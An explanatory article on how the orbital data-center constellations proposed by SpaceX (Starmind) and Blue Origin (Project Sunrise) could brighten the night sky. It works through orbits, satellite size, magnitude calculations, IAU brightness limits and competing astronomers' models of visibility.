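# How orbital data centers planned by SpaceX and Blue Origin could brighten the night sky and affect astronomy

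## What do SpaceX and Blue Origin plan to launch, and why are astronomers worried?

An orbital data center is a satellite that carries computing hardware, powered by large solar arrays and cooled by radiators. Two American rocket companies want to launch them in numbers far beyond anything now in orbit. Elon Musk's SpaceX has applied to launch up to one million, under the name Starmind, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600, under the name Project Sunrise. Both companies applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites in the United States. The FCC approved SpaceX's application in part and with conditions on 25 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

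Satellites reflect sunlight, and large ones can look bright. On 20 August 2026, Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever* reported astronomers' warning that the new satellites could be regularly visible at dusk and dawn, even from cities. The warning is based on calculations by Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), three astronomers at Canadian universities who posted their paper, *Rings in the Sky*, on 3 August. They simulated Starmind, Project Sunrise and a smaller third constellation, and counted the satellites visible from different latitudes at different times of year. In the most extreme case, with the whole Starmind fleet in orbit and no strong dimming, visible satellites would outnumber visible stars by about 100 to 1.

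The same article included a much milder picture from Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech. He animated the constellations first without any dimming, then with the reflectivity that observers have measured for Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet satellites, which the company has engineered to reflect less light. In the second version, the bright rings are reduced to scattered faint points that are barely visible in the evening light. The effect on the night sky therefore depends heavily on how much light each satellite sends to the ground. Boley and colleagues know of no operator of a large constellation that has published enough detail to calculate this precisely.

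Astronomers also worry that the satellites' heat and radio emissions could disturb infrared observations and radio telescopes, respectively. Satellites would cross the field of view of space telescopes, too. Gaspar Bakos, a Princeton astronomer who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that light pollution is now concentrated around cities, whereas satellites would leave "no place to retreat from them." A week after the FCC's approval, Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* that a science group had warned Starmind could disrupt astronomical research.

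### Why put data centers in orbit?

Data centers on the ground need land, electricity and, usually, water for cooling. Those in the United States used 176 million megawatt-hours in 2023, a little over 4 percent of the country's electricity, according to a Scientific American opinion column, *It's time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*. Artificial intelligence is increasing that demand. In orbit, solar power is plentiful, and data centers would need no land or cooling water. In its response to critics at the FCC, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX bases its case on "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling." Musk wrote in a statement quoted by Sky & Telescope, "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale."

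Cooling a satellite is harder than the phrase "cold of space" suggests, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it from its surfaces, so the more computing it does, the more radiator area it needs. The column, which opposes the plan on almost every other ground, says this is no showstopper because Starlink satellites already cool themselves the same way. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a widely used catalog of satellites, doubts the economics more broadly, and told Sky & Telescope that he was not convinced the plan was "a good idea or even a viable idea." The magazine also cited a 2025 study which found that, with present technology, launch emissions would outweigh the carbon saved by using solar power and cooling in space.

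Orbital data centers need large surfaces for power and cooling, and to get steady power they need an orbit that seldom enters the Earth's shadow. Both features also tend to make satellites bright in the night sky.

### Starmind

SpaceX filed its application on 30 January 2026. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a system of up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. Some would be in Sun-synchronous orbits, and the others in orbits inclined 30 degrees to the equator.

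A Sun-synchronous orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right inclination, a little more than 90 degrees, the plane rotates by about one degree a day and so makes one full turn a year. The required inclination rises with altitude, from 97.7 degrees at about 575 km to 99.4 degrees near 1,000 km. A terminator orbit is a Sun-synchronous orbit whose plane lies along the terminator, the line between day and night. A satellite in this orbit always flies above places where it is dusk or dawn and is in sunlight nearly all the time.

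Satellites can fly such an orbit in two ways, heading north over either the evening side or the morning side of the Earth. Neither path passes exactly over the poles, so the two orbital planes cross at a shallow angle. SpaceX wants to use both, which would form two rings, or bands of satellites that share nearly the same orbital plane. Boley and colleagues call this pair of rings an "X-ring."

SpaceX said that its satellites in higher Sun-synchronous orbits would be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, according to SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. But the ring of satellites turns about Earth's tilted axis, so around one solstice or the other, part of a low ring passes through Earth's shadow. Boley and colleagues estimate that satellites need an altitude of about 1,400 km to stay in sunlight all year. Every orbit on SpaceX's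 latest list is lower than that, so around that solstice its satellites would have to run on batteries or pause heavy work for part of each orbit.

The satellites inclined at about 30 degrees form a shell, a layer spread over many orbital planes around the Earth. They pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, year-round. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX intends them to handle peaks in demand, while the Sun-synchronous satellites carry the steady load.

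The first application gave few specifics. At the FCC's request SpaceX (2026) supplied an updated configuration in a letter of 29 May, with six groups of orbits:

| Altitude (km) | Inclination (degrees) | Kind | Maximum number of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550–568 | 26–32 | Shell | 99,900 |
| 565–585 | 97.7 | Terminator rings | 99,980 |
| 686–718 | 30 | Shell | 249,750 |
| 707–744 | 97.2 | Terminator rings | 244,860 |
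| 946–978 | 30 | Shell | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | 99.4 | Terminator rings | 253,880 |
| Total as SpaceX gives it | | | 1,000,000 |
| Actual sum of the six groups | | | 1,198,120 |

The letter does not explain the gap between the last two rows. The column lists a maximum for each group, and SpaceX asked for flexibility in how it deploys, so the company may plan to fly no more than a million satellites at once and not yet have decided where. Boley and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and modeled all 1,198,120, so their counts describe a fleet about a fifth larger than the one SpaceX asked for. SpaceX also lists an inclination a degree too low for a Sun-synchronous orbit at 707 to 744 km, which needs about 98.3 degrees. Boley and colleagues avoid such errors by calculating the inclination from the altitude.

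The terminator rings would be crowded because SpaceX plans only two planes at each altitude step, each with about 5,000 to 5,800 satellites, or one every eight or nine kilometers along the orbit. The company plans to start with the two groups below 600 km, which would hold about 200,000 satellites, a sixth of the listed total.

### How large are the satellites?

Estimates of the satellites' length have come down since the early guesses. In February McDowell pictured something "probably 100 meters (330 feet) tip to tip," and details that Musk gave soon afterwards pointed to 170 meters, according to Sky & Telescope. When the FCC approved the constellation, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) put the length at 70 to 75 meters.

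A satellite's brightness depends more on its area than its length. In its May letter, SpaceX said each satellite below 600 km would have a mass of three metric tons and a total area of 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiators. That leaves about 700 square meters for the solar arrays, nearly a third of the panel area of the International Space Station. A million satellites of this size would have a combined area of 800 square kilometers, slightly more than the land area of New York City.

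These numbers may change. In another letter, dated 16 September, SpaceX mentioned the possibility of satellites with 1,500 square meters. Boley and colleagues note this in a footnote but use 800 square meters in their calculations. SpaceX has also told the FCC that it will fly different versions of the hardware in different shells, so the May figure is not binding for the five-sixths of the listed satellites that would fly above 600 km.

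Musk presented a design called AI1 on 12 June. It measures about 70 by 20 meters when unfolded and sustains roughly 120 kilowatts of computing, according to a news digest, Particle.news' *SpaceX Seeks Permission for Up to 1 Million Orbital AI Data‑Center Satellites* (2026). That power is plausible for the filed area of 700 square meters, which would intercept about 950 kilowatts of sunlight when facing the Sun. The satellite would have to turn only an eighth of this into computing power. At its full size of a million such satellites, Starmind would have 120 gigawatts, about six times what American data centers drew on average in 2023.

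### Project Sunrise

Blue Origin's plan is smaller and simpler. Its filing, quoted by Boley and colleagues, asks for up to 51,600 satellites in circular Sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km, with inclinations of 97 to 104 degrees. Each plane would hold roughly 300 to 1,000 satellites, which implies about 50 to 170 planes. From the filing's sample orbits and the satellites' need for sunlight, Boley and colleagues infer that the plan uses both kinds of terminator orbit, which would form an X-ring like SpaceX's but much thicker from bottom to top. The plan has no shell at 30 degrees. The highest satellites, above 1,400 km, would have year-round sunlight, which Starmind's orbits lack.

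The size of Blue Origin's Project Sunrise satellites is the main unknown. Boley and colleagues had no detailed information about it, so they assumed that each satellite would match SpaceX's 800 square meters. Any prediction of how bright Project Sunrise will look depends on that assumption. Blue Origin also hasn't announced whether or how it would dim its satellites. In August, Scientific American found that SpaceX had promised dimming measures in its filings and that other companies had publicized none.

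A third application shows how wrong the guess could be. Cowboy Space, a start-up, has filed for a single ring of 20,000 satellites called Stampede. A sketch the company gave the FCC in June implies that each satellite would have about 4,800 square meters of solar panels, six times the whole area of the SpaceX satellite and more than twice the panel area of the space station. By September the company put the area at 3,870 square meters.

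Starlink, today's largest constellation, has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, more than all other working satellites combined. Starmind would be nearly 100 times as large, and Project Sunrise alone would be about five times as large. Boley and colleagues acknowledge that companies often apply for more orbits than they end up using, but they took the filings at face value because several operators are now asking for such extreme numbers.

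### How astronomers measure brightness

Astronomers measure the brightness of a star or satellite in magnitudes. Brighter objects have lower magnitudes. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, has a magnitude of about −1.5, and the faintest stars that most people can see from a dark place are near magnitude 6. A moderately light-polluted sky hides stars fainter than about magnitude 5. Boley and colleagues count around 500 stars that remain visible at any one time under such a sky.

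For two objects that send us amounts of light F₁ and F₂, the difference in magnitude is

m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(F₁ / F₂).

If nothing else about SpaceX's satellite changes, increasing its area from 800 to 1,500 square meters, the two figures SpaceX has given, multiplies the reflected light by 1.875. The base-10 logarithm of 1.875 is 0.273, and 2.5 times that is 0.68, so the larger satellite is about 0.7 magnitude brighter. Because even a large change in light changes the magnitude only modestly, dimming a satellite from magnitude 5 to magnitude 7 means removing 84 percent of its light.

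A satellite also looks fainter when it is farther away, because its light weakens with the square of the distance. Beyond 550 km, this adds 5 log₁₀(distance / 550 km) to its magnitude, so the same satellite in the same pose looks 1.3 magnitudes fainter at 1,000 km than at 550 km. To compare satellites fairly, astronomers often convert their measurements to the magnitude each satellite would have at 550 km from the observer.

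The sky between the stars has some brightness even far from any town. Astronomers measure it in magnitudes per square arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A dark sky measures about 22, which means that each square arcsecond gives as much light as a star of magnitude 22. As with stars, a lower number means more light, and a 10 percent increase in brightness lowers the number by only 0.1. Satellites can add to this background because the air scatters their light, as it does light from a city.

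After sunset the ground lies in the Earth's shadow, but a satellite high above can still be sunlit and therefore visible. Astronomers count twilight as over when the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. A satellite straight overhead at 550 km stays sunlit until the Sun is about 23 degrees down, and one at 1,000 km until it is 30 degrees down. Near the equator, where the Sun sinks steeply, the lower satellite stays lit for an hour and a half after sunset and the higher one for two hours. The American Astronomical Society (2026), the main body of professional astronomers in the United States, has pointed out that lower satellites therefore leave more of the night dark. It added that lower orbits are not a complete remedy, because astronomers often make critical observations during twilight.

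### The brightness limit astronomers have asked for

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of the profession, recommends that satellites up to 550 km be fainter than magnitude 7. Above that altitude they should be fainter than

7 + 2.5 log₁₀(altitude / 550 km).

The limit is therefore about 7.6 at 1,000 km, where Starmind's highest satellites would fly, and 8.3 at 1,800 km, where Project Sunrise's highest would fly.

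Boley and colleagues give two reasons for the magnitude 7 limit. First, an object of that magnitude is just too faint for the unaided eye to see, so a satellite that meets the limit doesn't affect the naked-eye view of the stars. Second, in the electronic detectors of large telescopes, a pixel that receives too much light stops responding in proportion to it. A bright satellite can then leave false "ghost" trails elsewhere in the image, which are harder to remove than the satellite's own streak.

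The altitude term also comes from how detectors work. The light a pixel collects from a satellite depends on the satellite's brightness and on how long it takes to cross the pixel. A higher satellite moves more slowly across the sky, so at twice the altitude it takes about twice as long to cross and must be half as bright to leave the same mark. In magnitudes, this adjustment is 2.5 log₁₀ of the altitude ratio.

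A satellite's light falls with the square of its distance, while the brightness limit tightens only in direct proportion to distance, so a given satellite comes closer to complying the higher it flies. Raising it from 550 to 1,000 km gains about 0.65 magnitude relative to the limit. However, the IAU separately asks for satellites to stay below 600 km, so that they spend more of the night in shadow. Boley and colleagues call this altitude advice "a compromise, of sorts," and judge terminator rings of data centers incompatible with it. Only the lowest two of Starmind's six groups would meet the altitude advice.

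The recommendations are not binding unless a regulator adopts them. SpaceX and Amazon have voluntarily darkened their internet satellites, with varying success, but satellites in orbit are still much brighter than recommended. AST SpaceMobile, which is launching very large satellites to serve mobile phones, does not intend to meet the limit and plans instead to explore changes in how it operates them. According to Boley and colleagues, some operators that once aimed for magnitude 7 have dropped the goal as unrealistic; they cite a 2020 SpaceX statement as an example of the earlier goal.

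## How bright would a single data-center satellite be?

Astronomers' estimates for one of SpaceX's planned data-center satellites range from about magnitude 1, which would place it among the brightest stars, to about magnitude 6, which is barely visible to the naked eye. Most of this hundredfold difference in brightness comes from different assumptions about what the satellite's surfaces are made of and which way they face, and SpaceX has published little about either.

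### What sets the brightness

The amount of light a satellite reflects is proportional to its sunlit area multiplied by its reflectivity (or albedo), the share of light that a surface reflects. A small bright part can therefore reflect more light than a large dark one. For example, a 100-square-meter white radiator that reflects 90 percent of the light returns about two and a half times as much as a 700-square-meter solar array that reflects 5 percent.

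A satellite's brightness also depends on its phase angle, which is the angle at the satellite between the directions to the Sun and the observer. When this angle is small, the observer sees the sunlit side, as with a full Moon. At 90 degrees the observer sees a round object half lit, and near 180 degrees only its dark side. A satellite straight overhead at sunset has a phase angle of 90 degrees.

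Surfaces also differ in how they spread light. A matte white panel reflects diffusely, so people over a wide area see it at moderate brightness. A smooth surface, such as the cover of a solar cell, reflects much of its light specularly, in one direction. Because the Sun is half a degree wide, even a perfectly flat mirror 1,000 km up would spread its beam over a patch of ground about 9 km wide. The satellite's motion would sweep that patch past an observer in a second or two, producing a glint. Observers outside the patch would see almost no light from the mirror.

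### Treating the satellite as a sphere

Boley and colleagues avoid guessing the satellite's shape. They replace it with a Lambertian sphere, a ball with a perfectly diffuse surface, which looks the same however it is turned. Its magnitude is

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀{(2ζ / 3π²) [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ]} + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ.

- V is the magnitude in yellow-green light, and −26.77 is the Sun's own magnitude. The remaining terms give how much fainter than the Sun the satellite looks.
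- ζ is the cross-sectional area multiplied by the reflectivity. With 800 square meters and a reflectivity of 0.2, it is 160 square meters.
- φ is the phase angle in radians. The square bracket falls from π when the observer sees the whole sunlit side to 1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.
- R is the distance in meters.
- kχ is the dimming by the air. χ, the airmass, is the amount of air that the light crosses compared with a path straight down, and k is 0.15 magnitude.

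Take a satellite 1,000 km overhead at sunset. The phase angle is 90 degrees, so the square bracket equals 1. The fraction in front of it is 2 × 160 / 3π², or 10.8, and 2.5 times its logarithm is 2.58. The distance term is 30 and the air adds 0.15. The result is

V = −26.77 − 2.58 + 30 + 0.15 = 0.80,

about the brightness of Altair, one of the dozen or so brightest stars. The IAU brightness limit at that altitude is 7.65. The difference of 6.85 magnitudes means that the satellite is about 550 times too bright.

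To meet the limit, ζ would have to shrink from 160 square meters to about 0.3. An object of 800 square meters would need a reflectivity of 0.04 percent, but ordinary black paint reflects a few percent. Black paint would therefore not be enough, and the satellite would also have to reflect light away from observers.

The satellite's brightness changes as it crosses the sky. At 10 degrees above the horizon, it is about 2,760 km away, and its light passes through more than five times as much air as it would from overhead. If the phase angle is still 90 degrees, it fades to magnitude 3.7, which is easy to see from a dark place. If it is overhead at the end of twilight, when the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon, more of its sunlit side faces the ground and it brightens to about magnitude 0.3.

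The reflectivity of 0.2 comes from earlier work in which Boley and colleagues found that a sphere reproduced the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021. They use the sphere as a reference and expect any serious dimming to make real satellites much fainter than it. The formula can also underestimate brightness, because a sphere cannot produce glints like the flares for which the older Iridium phone satellites were notorious.

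### Modeling each surface separately

Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, took the opposite approach in a study of the Rubin Observatory, a large survey telescope in Chile. They modeled the satellite's body, solar array and radiators separately, then added up the light each would send to the telescope. For the body and array, they used reflection functions based on Starlink hardware. These functions describe how much of the light arriving from any direction is reflected in each direction, so they cover both diffuse light and glints.

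In their model, the satellite's body is about 7 by 3.5 meters. The radiator is a flat sheet with two faces of 110 square meters each, and each face diffusely reflects 90 percent of the light that hits it. The radiator stays nearly edge-on to the Sun but wobbles by 5 degrees. That tilt exposes the equivalent of only about 10 square meters to full sunlight, but that is enough to brighten satellites across the whole simulation.

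Jangid and colleagues assume a larger solar array than the one SpaceX has filed. They assume that each satellite needs 400 kilowatts and scale up from a Starlink-type array that produces 25 kilowatts from 105 square meters, which gives about 1,680 square meters. The filed array of about 700 square meters would produce roughly 170 kilowatts by the same rule, which fits better with the 120 kilowatts of computing that Musk has announced. Using the filed area would make the array's share of the satellite's light about one magnitude fainter. But SpaceX has since mentioned satellites of 1,500 square meters, so the larger array may be closer to what it builds.

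They also tilt the array 20 degrees from the Sun toward the ground. Solar cells weaken with age, so operators often fit a slightly oversized array and point it a little off the Sun at first. A 20-degree tilt reduces power by only 6 percent but greatly changes where the array reflects sunlight.

An array that squarely faces the Sun sends its specular reflection back toward the Sun. Tilting the array 20 degrees toward the ground turns the reflected beam by twice that angle, and 40 degrees is steep enough for the beam to hit the Earth from an altitude of 1,000 km. The beam lands in daylight if the satellite is right above the terminator, but it can reach people and telescopes in the dark if the satellite is farther over the night side.

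The tilt also affects diffuse light. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (Caddy, Catsamas et al., 2026) gives a formula in which the light from a flat diffuse panel is proportional to the cosine of the angle at which sunlight arrives times the cosine of the viewing angle. At sunset, an array that squarely faces the Sun is edge-on to an observer directly below, who sees no diffuse light from it. If the array were tilted 20 degrees toward the ground, 700 square meters with a reflectivity of 0.2 would shine at about magnitude 0.5 from 1,000 km. SpaceX slides list oversized arrays that can point off the Sun as a way to reduce reflections, so the company could also use a tilt to keep light away from the ground.

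Jangid and colleagues simulated one year and found that sunlit satellites would cross the telescope's view about nine million times. The most common brightness was near magnitude 6, from diffuse and moderately directional reflection. Satellites whose arrays came close to the mirror angle formed a brighter group at magnitudes 2 to 4. The satellite was brighter than magnitude 7 in about 84 percent of crossings and brighter than magnitude 2 in 2.5 percent.

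### Why the two models differ

Satellites are typically much brighter in Boley and colleagues' model than in the surface-by-surface model, although the ranges overlap and Boley and colleagues write that they roughly match. On a winter evening at latitude 30 degrees, about 60 percent of the Starmind satellites they count as magnitude 7 or brighter are brighter than magnitude 3. Distance does not explain the difference, because their sphere would still be near magnitude 2.5 at 2,000 km. Size does not explain it either, because the satellite in the surface-by-surface model is larger.

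The estimates most likely differ because they assume different surfaces. The sphere's reflectivity comes from early Starlinks, while Jangid and colleagues based the body and array on later models, after SpaceX had begun to reduce reflections. Their peak near magnitude 6 is a reasonable guess for a satellite that uses the later Starlinks' materials, but the sphere's magnitude of 0.8 is a better guess for one that reflects as much light per square meter as the early Starlinks did.

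Measurements of satellites already in orbit show that a single satellite's brightness can vary widely around its average. BlueBird 6, a very large phone satellite from AST SpaceMobile, has an average magnitude of 3.85 with a standard deviation of 1.55, according to *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites* (2026). The range within one standard deviation of the average is 2.3 to 5.4, a factor of 17 in light. Amazon's internet satellites are much fainter, averaging magnitude 6.93 when scaled to a distance of 1,000 km, according to *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites* (2026). The sphere in the worked example would give roughly 300 times as much light as an average Amazon satellite.

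### Structures kilometers wide

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy 2026) predicts a much brighter object, with a magnitude of −7 to −5.5, several times brighter than Venus at its peak. But that estimate is for a single structure that generates 5 gigawatts. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so at 25 percent efficiency the structure would need about 15 square kilometers of solar panels, nearly 19,000 times the area of the satellite in SpaceX's filing.

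Marcy then scales up from existing Starlinks, which have about 105 square meters of panels and usually appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5. His structure has about 140,000 times that area, so it would reflect about 140,000 times as much light and appear about 13 magnitudes brighter, assuming its builders dim it as well as SpaceX has dimmed Starlink. It would look almost as wide as the full Moon. By contrast, a 70-meter satellite 1,000 km away spans about 14 arcseconds, which the eye sees as a point.

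Caddy and colleagues cite a 2024 white paper in which the start-up Starcloud proposed a data center measuring 4 by 4 km. But Boley and colleagues note that in September 2026, Starcloud gave the FCC a possible area of 1,320 square meters per satellite, which is about 12,000 times smaller.

The scaling method still works at realistic sizes. The array in SpaceX's filing has 6.7 times the area of Starlink's panels, which would make the satellite about 2.1 magnitudes brighter. Starlink satellites are magnitude 6 to 7.5, so this one would be about magnitude 4 to 5.5, between the typical values from the sphere model and the surface-by-surface model. This estimate again assumes that SpaceX dims the satellite as effectively as it dims Starlink.

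### Satellites lit by the Moon

When a satellite is in the Earth's shadow, the Sun cannot light it, but the Moon sometimes can. Caddy and colleagues measured how bright the moonlit International Space Station looked from Sydney around the full Moon of June 2025, using a 0.6-meter telescope. In 147 detections, its median magnitude was 12.0, about 13 magnitudes fainter than in daytime observations. Simulations indicated that much of the light had reflected off the moonlit Earth onto the station's underside.

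The estimate for data centers uses the fact that the Sun is about 400,000 times, or 14 magnitudes, brighter than the full Moon, so a Starlink that appears at magnitude 6 in sunlight would be near magnitude 20 in moonlight. A structure of 16 square kilometers has about 730,000 times the area of that Starlink's solar array, so it would appear at magnitude 5.3, just bright enough to see without a telescope in a dark sky.

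SpaceX's 800 square meters is 1/20,000 of that area, which makes the satellite 10.8 magnitudes fainter. At about magnitude 16, it would be some 10,000 times too faint to see with the naked eye and more than 2,000 times fainter than the IAU limit at 1,000 km. Caddy and colleagues conclude that moonlit data centers are unlikely to be a problem for the Rubin Observatory, even at the largest size they considered.

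### What the operators have not published

In its March reply to critics, SpaceX called brightness mitigation "a core design criterion." Its May letter gives the satellite's area and mass but no reflectivity, materials or pointing angles. Blue Origin has not even published its satellite's area. The table shows roughly how much each missing detail could affect brightness.

| Unknown | Values to compare | Effect |
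|---|---|---|
| Area of SpaceX's satellite | 800 or 1,500 square meters | 0.7 magnitude |
| Area of Blue Origin's satellite | 800 square meters, as Boley and colleagues assume, or 3,870, as in Cowboy Space's plan | 1.7 magnitudes |
| Reflectivity of the solar array | 0.05 or 0.20, the range Marcy gives for existing panels | 1.5 magnitudes in the array's light |
| Direction of the radiators | 5 degrees from edge-on to the Sun, or facing it | 11 times as much sunlight on the radiator |
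| Tilt of the array | Squarely facing the Sun, or 20 degrees toward the ground | From no light to magnitude 0.5 for a diffuse array overhead at sunset |
| Smoothness of the surfaces | Typical reflection or a glint in the model of Jangid and colleagues | 2 to 4 magnitudes |

Area, the one detail SpaceX has filed, affects brightness less than most of the others. Reflectivity is difficult to determine even for satellites in orbit. *Diffuse and specular brightness models applied to LEO satellites* (2026) reports fits to observations of the OneWeb internet satellites. A purely diffuse sphere model gave an area times reflectivity of about 0.13 square meters, and including specular reflection raised the value to between 0.40 and 0.47. A reflectivity measured with one model therefore cannot simply be used in another.

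Glints have the widest range of possible brightness. If a 700-square-meter array were perfectly flat and reflected 5 percent of the sunlight like a mirror, it would briefly look brighter than a half Moon from 1,000 km away. Real arrays aren't perfectly flat, and they scatter light. Both effects spread and weaken the beam, but how much depends on details that only the manufacturer knows.

All these estimates are for satellites working normally in their final orbits. Boley and colleagues expect about 7 percent of a constellation to be climbing to those orbits or descending from them at any time, assuming a five-year life and two months for each trip. Those satellites may be folded or facing a different direction, and no operator has said how bright they would be.

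## When and where would the satellites be seen, and would they outnumber the stars?

In the simulation by Boley and colleagues, about 79,000 Starmind satellites would be brighter than magnitude 5 at 6 p.m. in midwinter at latitude 30 degrees, compared with 470 stars. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) estimated that close to 2,000 satellites in a constellation of similar size would be visible. The estimates differ mainly because Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, assumed much fainter satellites. When and where satellites are sunlit depends on geometry and is far less uncertain than their brightness.

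### How long a satellite stays in sunlight

Imagine a ray of sunlight that just grazes the Earth and continues into space above the night side. A satellite that crosses this ray is about to enter the Earth's shadow. The satellite, the point where the ray grazes the ground and the center of the Earth form a right triangle. One side is the Earth's radius, R, and the longest side is R + h, where h is the satellite's altitude. The angle at the Earth's center is therefore

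θ = arccos[R / (R + h)].

At the grazing point, the Sun is on the horizon. The Sun is one degree lower for each degree an observer is farther into the night, so a satellite straight overhead goes dark when the Sun is θ below the horizon.

Satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side stay lit for longer because they are above places where it is earlier in the evening. By the same triangle, a satellite on the horizon is above a place θ away from the observer, so it can stay lit until the Sun is 2θ below the observer's horizon.

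| Altitude (km) | Sun's depth when an overhead satellite goes dark | Sun's depth when the last satellite on the horizon goes dark |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 23° | 46° |
| 1,000 | 30° | 60° |
| 1,400 | 35° | 70° |
| 1,800 | 39° | 78° |

Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, calculated how many hours a night some part of a shell would be visible. They counted only satellites at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and only times when the Sun is at least 12 degrees below it. At latitude 30 degrees south, the total is about 2 hours for a shell at 350 km, 3.6 hours at 550 km and 7 to 8 hours at 1,200 km, evening and morning combined.

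A few satellites can stay sunlit much later than these overhead limits suggest. A satellite at 1,000 km can be in sunlight somewhere in the sky until the Sun is more than 60 degrees below the horizon, although late at night the satellite would be low. At Paranal, an observatory in northern Chile, the Sun is that far down for only about two hours a night around the equinoxes and four in midwinter, according to Hainaut. In summer it never gets that low.

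Before SpaceX filed its detailed orbits, the astronomer John Barentine told Sky & Telescope that the satellites "would be visible probably all night long over much of the Earth." That was reasonable given the first application, which allowed altitudes up to 2,000 km. At that height, an overhead satellite stays sunlit until the Sun is 40 degrees below the horizon. The detailed orbits stop at about 1,000 km, so his description now fits high latitudes better than the rest of the world.

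### How the rings keep to dusk and dawn

A terminator orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun, so the Earth's rotation carries everyone outside the polar regions under the ring at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day of the year. The Landsat satellites, which photograph the Earth's surface, use Sun-synchronous orbits for the same regularity, which NASA says minimizes changes in the lighting of the ground below.

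These are solar times, meaning that noon is when the Sun is highest. Clock time can differ by an hour or more, depending on daylight saving and on where a town lies in its time zone.

Marcy describes satellites in terminator orbits as always sunlit, but Starmind's rings are low enough that their satellites would pass through Earth's shadow around one solstice or the other.

The cause is a combination of two tilts. At a solstice, the Earth's axis leans 23.4 degrees toward or away from the Sun. The orbit leans another i − 90 degrees from the axis, where i is its inclination. At one solstice the two tilts add up, and the far end of the ring reaches 23.4° + i − 90° past the terminator into the night side. Satellites there are in sunlight only if that angle is smaller than θ. Setting the two angles equal gives the lowest altitude with sunlight all year:

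h = R [1 / cos(23.4° + i − 90°) − 1].

The ring of satellites and the sunlight reach equally far into the night at an altitude of about 1,400 km. The orbit's inclination there is 101.4 degrees, so the ring reaches about 35 degrees into the night, as does the sunlight. At 1,000 km, the ring reaches 33 degrees but the sunlight only 30. At 575 km, the ring reaches 31 degrees and the sunlight 23.

The eclipse season lasts about two months for a ring at 1,000 km. At its peak, each satellite spends about 13 minutes of a 105-minute orbit in shadow. At 575 km the season lasts about three months, with up to 21 minutes of shadow in a 96-minute orbit.

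Starmind's paired rings tilt in opposite directions. Around the December solstice, one has a dark stretch over the far north, and around the June solstice, the other has one over the far south. Each dark stretch is therefore near the pole where it is winter, so fewer satellites are visible there during the longest nights on Earth.

### What people would see

Near the equator, the Sun sets at about 6 p.m. all year, just as the rings are overhead. In Pultarova (2026), *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky*, Samantha Lawler, an astronomer who helped make the simulation, says that people there would see an X of slowly moving satellites after sunset and again in the early morning. The X would sink in the west during the evening. Marcy calculated that satellites at 500 km would set about 90 minutes after sunset, because θ is 22 degrees at that altitude and the Earth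 turns 15 degrees an hour. Satellites at 1,000 km would set two hours after sunset, and Project Sunrise's highest ones a little over two and a half.

Away from the equator, the two rings appear as separate bands. At latitude 30 degrees, one passes overhead at about 5:40 p.m. and the other at about 6:20 p.m. The same article quotes a prediction that the ring would be brighter than the full Moon. That prediction covers both the data centers and the tens of thousands of mirrors that another company, Reflect Orbital, wants to launch to light up the ground at night.

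The rings are highest at 6 p.m. all year, but the time of sunset changes, so their visibility depends on the season. At latitude 30 degrees in midsummer, the Sun is still 11 degrees above the horizon at 6 p.m., so the rings are highest in daylight. At the equinoxes, the Sun is just setting at that time. In midwinter, it is already 11 degrees below the horizon, and the rings cross the top of a nearly dark sky. At latitude 50 degrees in midwinter, the sky is fully dark by 6 p.m., and satellites at 1,000 km would not set until after 9 p.m. The same happens in reverse before sunrise.

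Boley and colleagues count tens of thousands of bright satellites at sunset from nearly everywhere on Earth in every season, including summer. But the sky at sunset is much too bright for anyone to see a magnitude 5 point of light. By the time it is dark enough in summer, the rings are low in the sky or gone.

Jangid and colleagues found a different seasonal pattern over the Rubin Observatory, at latitude 30 degrees south. They mapped the sky at different times of year with the Sun about 21 degrees below the horizon, and found the fewest sunlit terminator satellites in July, the southern winter. This is hard to reconcile with the geometry. In midwinter at that latitude, the Sun reaches 21 degrees below the horizon at about 6:45 p.m., when the rings are still roughly 25 to 35 degrees above it. In midsummer, the Sun reaches that point at about 9 p.m., after the rings have set. The result may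 come from how their model places the rings over the year, and the winter peak looks more convincing.

A ring over the pole never sets for people within θ of the pole. For satellites at 1,000 km, that means everyone beyond latitude 60 degrees. Boley and colleagues simulated the view of Project Sunrise from 68 degrees north, about the latitude of Inuvik in Canada. In the simulation, part of the ring is visible 24 hours a day at the December solstice, when the Sun does not rise. Its thickness and brightness change as the Earth's rotation changes the viewing angle. Antarctic research stations would have a similar view in June.

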